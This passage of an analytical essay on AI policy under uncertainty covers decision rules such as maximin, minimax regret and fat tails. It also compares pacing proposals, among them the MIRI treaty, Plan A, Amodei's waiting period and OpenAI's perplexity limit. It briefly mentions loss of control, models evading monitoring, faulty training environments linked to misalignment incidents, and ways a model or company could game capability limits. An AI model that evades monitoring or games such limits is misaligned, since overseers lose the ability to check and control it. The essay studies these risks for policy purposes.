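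Sunstein defends maximin against two familiar objections. Economists complain that it requires infinite risk aversion, since a person who follows it would give up almost certain wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person knows the odds, but under Knightian uncertainty the odds are unknown. Others, following Milton Friedman, deny that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the odds they believe in. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises, and that inferring probabilities from their behaviour doesn't make those probabilities well founded.

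He takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is between 1 and 5 per cent, even if they can say nothing more. He calls this bounded uncertainty. If the upper bound is tiny, the complaint about excessive caution still applies.

Whether to follow maximin should depend mainly on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could end anywhere from −5 to 10 and another anywhere from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is less bad. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Where two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, Sunstein would consider maximax, which picks the option with the best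 possible outcome.

He also imagines a society that faces many possibly catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with others that are merely very bad but up to 90 per cent likely. Under maximin, it would have to spend heavily on every hazard in the first group. The money might run out after one or two, leaving nothing for the likely harms in the second.

He is torn about AI. He thinks eliminating its worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". But he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and that people who take too many of them will at least sleep better. This argument is convincing for measures whose own worst case is mild. He admits that no simple rule will work in the hardest cases, and a choice between two possible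 catastrophes is surely one of them.

Phillips-Robins agrees with Friedman, at least about policy decisions. A government can decline a bet, but it must have some AI policy, since doing nothing is also a policy. In the original example, a government that aims for the best average result and chooses to race is acting as if the chance that alignment is hard were below 33 per cent. It might as well state that assumption openly so that others can criticise it.

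Phillips-Robins and Sunstein disagree less than they seem to. Officials cannot avoid acting on some implied probability, as Phillips-Robins rightly says, but Sunstein is also right that this gives them no reason to trust it. They need to know only whether the true probability is above or below 33 per cent, which is easier than determining the exact number.

None of these rules covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. Manski accepts that the list of states contains only known unknowns. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) tries to account for the rest by giving weight to a leftover state for everything unlisted. It draws on the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argued that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the downsides of the less familiar option. This argument counts against superintelligence, the least familiar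 option, and also, though probably less, against a powerful global inspectorate.

### Fat tails on both sides

Adult heights cluster around the average, and nobody is ten feet tall. Other quantities have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve implies. Phillips-Robins cites US share prices from 1871 to 2021. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve, prices would have fallen by about 15 per cent in the worst month, but they fell by 26.4 per cent. Pandemics and wars are also fat-tailed, and the largest few account for most of the deaths.

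The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can undermine cost–benefit analysis. Climate scientists are 90 per cent confident that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the tail of the distribution is thin, but if it is fat, there is more than a 1 per cent chance of warming above ten. Nobody knows which is right, because no such warming has happened since scientists began measuring.

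Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss is infinite if the tail of possible losses is fat enough and people are averse to risk in the way economists usually assume. This implies that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid the danger. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because extinction sets a limit and people accept some risk of death for other goods. But the analyst then has to choose a value for extinction, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

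The payoff example shows how heavily. The table below keeps the chance of abuse at 30 per cent and makes the catastrophes worse.

| Score if racing meets hard alignment | Score if enforcers abuse their power under pacing | Racing has the higher expected value if the chance that alignment is hard is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 or 50, as before | 33% |
| −100 | 10 or 50, as before | 13% |
| −1,000 | 10 or 50, as before | 2% |
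| −1,000 | −1,000 | 31% |

As the score for loss of control worsens across the first three rows, the probability of hard alignment needed to justify pacing falls to 3 per cent. These rows apply Weitzman's argument only to loss of control. The last row applies it to tyranny as well, and the threshold returns almost to where it started. When the catastrophes on both sides are equally large and extreme enough, maximising expected value is nearly the same as minimising the chance of catastrophe, because the other outcomes are too small by comparison to affect the choice.

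So a fat tail is a strong argument for restraint only if restraint has a thinner tail, which is more likely to be true of a short pause than of a permanent ban. Anyone who considers extinction far worse than tyranny will reject the last row, because it gives both outcomes the same score.

Analysts weighing very large stakes are also tempted into what philosophers call fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else. The legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. By that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth at least $600 million. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and on this reasoning that suggestion alone might have been enough to stop physicists from building it.

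Phillips-Robins answers that extraordinary estimates deserve extra doubt. It is believable that a rule will save ten lives, but an estimate that it will save billions may be a mistake. Officials should therefore be sceptical of a calculation whose result depends on a one-in-a-billion chance that a treaty will save all future generations or enslave them. This is no reason to ignore a danger that many experts put at several per cent or more.

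### What agencies can do when the numbers are unreliable

Phillips-Robins proposed changes to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations. Agencies would still estimate costs and benefits for catastrophic risks. If the result depended on a very small probability of a very large loss, they would also have to make a case in words that a sceptical reader could find plausible. They would report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including expert estimates and their uncertainty, and would no longer ignore risks just because they fell below an arbitrary cut-off. The proposal would let people see and challenge an agency's guesses, though it would not settle whether the agency should support an AI treaty.

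Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. If a technology would cost society $500 million and its benefits would be between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake, even if nobody can estimate the benefits more precisely.

The same method narrows the dispute in the original example. If enforcers were certain to behave well, racing would have the higher expected value only when the chance that alignment is hard is below 14 per cent. If they were certain to abuse their power, that threshold would be 83 per cent. An official who puts the chance below 14 per cent can therefore choose racing, and one who puts it above 83 per cent can choose pacing, whatever they expect of the enforcers. Between those figures the choice also depends on how likely they think abuse is, and better safeguards against it would make pacing preferable for more people.

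Agencies can also combine partial evidence without claiming an exact answer. Manski criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of reporting a single figure that rests on weak assumptions. In his example, the records of three doctors show only that their patients' chance of survival lies between 40 and 70 per cent, 20 and 60 per cent, and 50 and 100 per cent. If it is credible that the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50 and 60 per cent. Combining three kinds of evidence about alignment might narrow the range for alignment in the same way, perhaps enough to place it on one side of a break-even point. But if one of the original ranges is wrong, the narrower combined range will be wrong too.

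Economists already use minimax regret when they do not know which model is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes several applications to climate policy. Manski and two colleagues applied the rule to a set of climate models instead of averaging them into one forecast. They looked for the policy that would fall least short of the best policy in the worst case across the models.

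Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to AI. A regulator must decide how a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including some in which safety research is unproductive and others in which its lessons don't carry over to stronger models. The regulator chooses from a list of divisions the one with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator would choose from the same list.

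In ten of the 13 cases, not knowing how productive safety research is raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, so the regulator can choose a sensible division of computing power without settling that question first. A robust division can still leave a high risk. In Gan's main scenario, the best fixed division that takes computing power only from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 per cent.

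In the other three cases, safety research also makes AI more capable, and the regret is much larger. Under one set of assumptions about what happens after superintelligence arrives, finding out in advance whether safety research has this effect would cut the worst regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. A regulator that can fund a study of only one of these questions should therefore choose the first.

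## Agreements designed to lower the risks on both sides

Maximin, minimax regret and expected value are rules for choosing from a fixed list of policies, but negotiators can also add better policies to the list. The best addition would be one that lowers the target risk without raising any other, as the adjustable airbag does. Graham and Wiener call this a risk-superior option.

Whether an AI agreement is risk-superior depends on what it replaces. Almost every form of restraint adds some danger compared with openness, because it delays benefits and gives inspectors power, but a well-designed restraint can be better in every respect than a cruder version of the same restraint. For example, inspectors who cannot tell what a chip is doing have to visit often and forbid many harmless uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis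 and colleagues, 2025) calls for states to develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves, which would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections. Until such monitoring works, inspectors would need constant physical access.

Few improvements have as little downside as that one. Most of the other ways of making restraint easier to reverse or less harmful reduce one danger but somewhat increase another.

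### Expiry dates and the difficulty of leaving

An expiry date ends an agreement automatically unless its members renew it. This guards against a pause becoming permanent through inertia, because officials who want to keep it have to make the case again. But companies and governments can also prepare for the date by stockpiling chips and new methods, which makes the jump in capability larger when the limits end.

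The rule for renewal matters as much as the date. Suppose two countries regularly review a treaty, and at each review, each country has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue, whatever the other wants.

| Rule | Still in force after 10 years | After 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends each year unless both renew it | 12% | Less than 0.1% |
| Ends every five years unless both renew it | 66% | 19% |
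| Continues each year unless both want to end it | 90% | 67% |

With yearly renewal, the treaty would probably collapse before it gained much time. Under the last rule, it would probably outlast most people now alive. The five-year term is a compromise, but it is less durable than it looks in the table, because a government that doubts its partner will renew is more likely to refuse as well.

Easy exit therefore limits entrenchment but weakens commitment, even before anyone leaves. A state that expects its rival to quit next year has a reason to prepare for a race this year. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling when each side wants to hold back only if the other does.

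A long notice period eases the conflict because it limits how long the treaty can bind an unwilling member and gives the others time to respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty would need stronger terms, since a country that kept its data centres could restart training within days. Inspectors would have to stay, and the country's chips would have to remain under seal, until the notice period ended.

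### Conditions for resuming and exemptions

Members can also tie the end of restraint to evidence instead of a date. If safety research goes well, development resumes sooner, and if it goes badly, nobody has to launch a dangerous system because a set date has arrived. The condition is hard to choose. Binder's rule implies that waiting for zero risk is too strict as long as the world faces other dangers, but a condition that a company can meet by writing a persuasive document is too weak.

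An agreement's default also determines who carries the burden of proof. If limits lapse on a set date unless evaluators find a specified danger, supporters of restraint carry it. If limits continue until developers show that their systems are safe, the developers carry it, as under the strong precautionary principle. Limits that lapse by default protect better against entrenchment but less well against loss of control.

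Exemptions could reduce the harm to patients and defenders, but somebody has to define them. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would exempt some safety research and narrow product development, which might allow a company to turn an existing model into a tool for doctors. They would also exempt outside access to models, because it spreads power and information.

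Companies would have an incentive to label capability research as exempt work. Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing power for capability research and 40 for exempt work, and a cap cuts the 60 to 30. If the company then secretly uses a quarter of its exempt computing power for capability research, that research gets 40 units, so the real cut is a third instead of a half. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss some that matters. The most robust rule would count everything the company does, and they suggest dropping the exemptions for safety and products if officials find it too hard to judge what qualifies.

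Defensive exemptions are especially easy to abuse because a model that is good at finding software flaws is usually also good at programming, and so can help to build its successor. Governments could limit this by exempting the use of approved models for defence but not the training of new ones. Defenders would then keep their current tools but might miss discoveries that need a stronger model, such as the lattice attack.

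### Sharing control and building the brakes

Divided oversight requires several bodies to agree before anyone uses a dangerous power, such as shutting down another country's data centres. This makes abuse harder, but every additional veto also slows the response to a real emergency. A treaty can require many signatures to authorise force, which protects members from the enforcers, and only a few to lift its limits on AI, so that vetoes are less likely to make them permanent.

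Carlsmith distinguishes using restraint from "building the brakes", which means preparing the ability to stop in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary. RAND's strategy of keeping options open is an example. Patients and defenders lose almost nothing from such preparation, and it shows a rival that the government is willing to cooperate.

The main drawback of monitoring is that a later government could misuse it, as Bostrom's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" suggests. A register of large data centres carries much less of this risk than a system for watching researchers, so governments could build the register first. They can't put off monitoring indefinitely, though. Scher and colleagues warn that it may become impossible if chips spread widely, more companies learn to make them, or AI starts improving itself rapidly.

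### The 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at the research institute MIRI, propose the strictest of the main agreements. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it can continue without a risk of catastrophe, potentially for decades. The limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty prohibits training.
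- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and the treaty would forbid new training runs even a third as large. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, so 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would make large secret training runs very slow, but it would not stop small ones.

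A fixed limit on computing power would also become weaker as methods improved, because developers would need less of it for a given result. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Members could sanction states that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

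The treaty would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. Having so few decision-makers would make it easier to adjust the limits as circumstances change, but it would also leave two governments in charge of everyone else's AI. Each would verify the other's compliance independently, so neither would have to trust a joint agency. This would not help a third country that thinks both are abusing their power.

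Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create some "pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. Their view is plausible for the first few years, when the alternative is a race for overwhelming power, but harder to accept for a regime that restricts research for decades and ends only when those in charge consider superintelligence safe.

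They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the halt has to be global because a pause by one country would gain little time. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They would introduce the treaty in stages, which would let governments test the inspections before depending on them.

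### Plan A and superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, prefers a long slowdown to a halt. Its *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A", a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This delay is much shorter than the decades-long pause also called "Plan A" in *Against SURA*.

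Plan A is essentially an arms control deal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the two countries would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each could take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners. They would not merge everything into one project. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

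This design addresses two dangers, since competition continues but nobody has to hurry. It also gives up less growth than a halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, says in Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, describe growth as "roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown, though this figure is part of a scenario, not a measurement. If AI short of superintelligence can achieve anything like that growth, it would probably also produce many new treatments. People whom only superintelligence could save would still die during the extra ten years.

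The most disputed feature of Plan A is openness about research. Developers would have to publish their ideas so that outsiders could check safety claims and nobody could gain a secret lead. A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* objects that someone might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The critic would restrict such advances to researchers with a security clearance, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

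Another participant points out that both governments would then know the method, and each could secretly run a superintelligence. Secrecy would reduce the danger from small groups but increase the danger from governments. A defender of the plan adds that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Plan A includes measures to slow the discovery of better methods, but it would not punish people for sharing them.

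Which danger is greater depends on how much hardware a superintelligence needs. If it needs a large data centre for the foreseeable future, openness is the better choice, because publication helps outsiders more than it helps secret projects. If it could run on a few dozen chips, publication might be disastrous. The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter Plan S, which Lifland equates with the 2025 treaty. In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors concedes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

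### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a much shorter slowdown. In September 2026 he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers spent it on alignment. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

In November Amodei turned this into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development. The government could block a dangerous model, but only through a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would also let US states pass stricter laws and keep companies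 liable for harm even if they complied with the legislation. Spreading authority among regulators, states and courts makes it harder for any one of them to control the rules.

The speed limit, the most unusual of the five, would require a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Hospitals and security teams could use the new model in the meantime, unless the government had blocked it for other reasons. Of all the measures here, this comes closest to being risk-superior to openness, because it slows the most dangerous use of AI without restricting the most valuable ones.

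It would not delay AI progress much, however. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how far several kinds of delay would push back the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
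| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous because Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid the rule by making many small upgrades. The figures are also medians from wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer.

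Research continues during the wait with older models and human researchers, which is probably why the delay is not much longer than the wait. The automation of office work is delayed more, perhaps because it comes later, when more of the research depends on AI. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a waiting period of about seven months would delay the automation of office work by a year, the lower end of Amodei's target.

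Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland considers this more useful than delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. In the model, that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the real effect would be slightly larger.

The main disagreement is over whether the United States can do enough without China. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks very small, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland expects the work to take far longer than the American lead will last, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement like Plan A or the 2025 treaty. The immediate pause he proposes would also show China that the United States is serious.

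Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian rivals, wants the benefits of AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. His September plan does include coordination with China as its third step, alongside export controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The modelled delay of 3.5 to 5 months just fits within the six months that Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause on its own. A waiting period is therefore feasible without China, but a slowdown of several years is not, unless export controls greatly lengthen the lead. Lifland is right that the two men's plans differ mostly because they disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei's approach avoids the dangers of a powerful global enforcer if a year or two is enough, but it would not allow enough time if alignment takes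 ten years.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei would rather block models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities. A cap is easier to measure, but it slows safe and unsafe research alike unless it has exemptions. Amodei's rule targets danger more directly but depends on evaluators who can recognise it. Lifland thinks disputed decisions about which models to block are unavoidable, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

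### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

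As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and:

> Perplexity = e^loss

Developers could each agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until monitoring reached a specified standard. They already measure perplexity during training. Better models have lower perplexity because they give the correct word a higher probability. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance, for example, has a perplexity of 8.

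Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but finds three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

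Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting words that contain Z, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. They still consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a written safety case, and they would accept it as one part of a larger system.

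Kaplan's third objection is that the limit could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. If companies cannot improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk offset. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods. The limit might therefore also create an overhang.

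Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others for a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5. Developers would also have more to dispute, because nobody has agreed on how to combine the measures.

The proposal's larger weakness is that it has no enforcement. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the article a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if other developers accept the principle and negotiate the details. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which is a good reason to want rules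 that bind its competitors too.

### The proposals compared

The 2025 treaty and Plan A do the most to prevent development from moving abroad but require the most enforcement. Amodei's waiting period harms patients and defenders the least but also provides the least extra time. OpenAI's proposal could resemble any of these, depending on where developers set the limits and whether governments enforce them.

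Parts of the proposals would work well together. The United States could adopt a waiting period now, build the means to verify a US–China agreement, and lengthen the wait if China joined. Replacing the treaty's open-ended halt with a five-year term would reduce the danger of entrenchment, though MIRI would probably object that solving alignment might take longer than that.

| Danger | 2025 treaty | Plan A | Amodei | OpenAI |
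| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Loss of control** | Stops large training runs and the most dangerous research | Gives alignment research about ten more years | Requires outside evaluation and delays the use of new models in AI research | Requires safeguards before each step; silent on where the first limit is |
| **Delay** | Keeps current AI but may postpone superintelligence for decades | Postpones superintelligence to 2040, with rapid growth until then | A few months for a 60–90 day wait | Limits can loosen; silent on how long each might last |
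| **Concentrated power** | Gives two governments control; accepts some authoritarian risk | Keeps many companies and countries involved and makes research public | Divides authority among evaluators, regulators, states and courts | Relies on competition; silent on who would enforce the limits |
| **Lost defences** | Defenders keep existing tools but get no larger new models | The announcement is silent | Defenders can use new models during the wait | Values AI for cyber defence; silent on exemptions |
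| **Displaced development** | Seeks worldwide membership, tracks chips and restricts research | Joint US–China regulation, with less protection against small groups | Export controls, with Chinese cooperation where possible | Shared limits for developers; silent on those who refuse |
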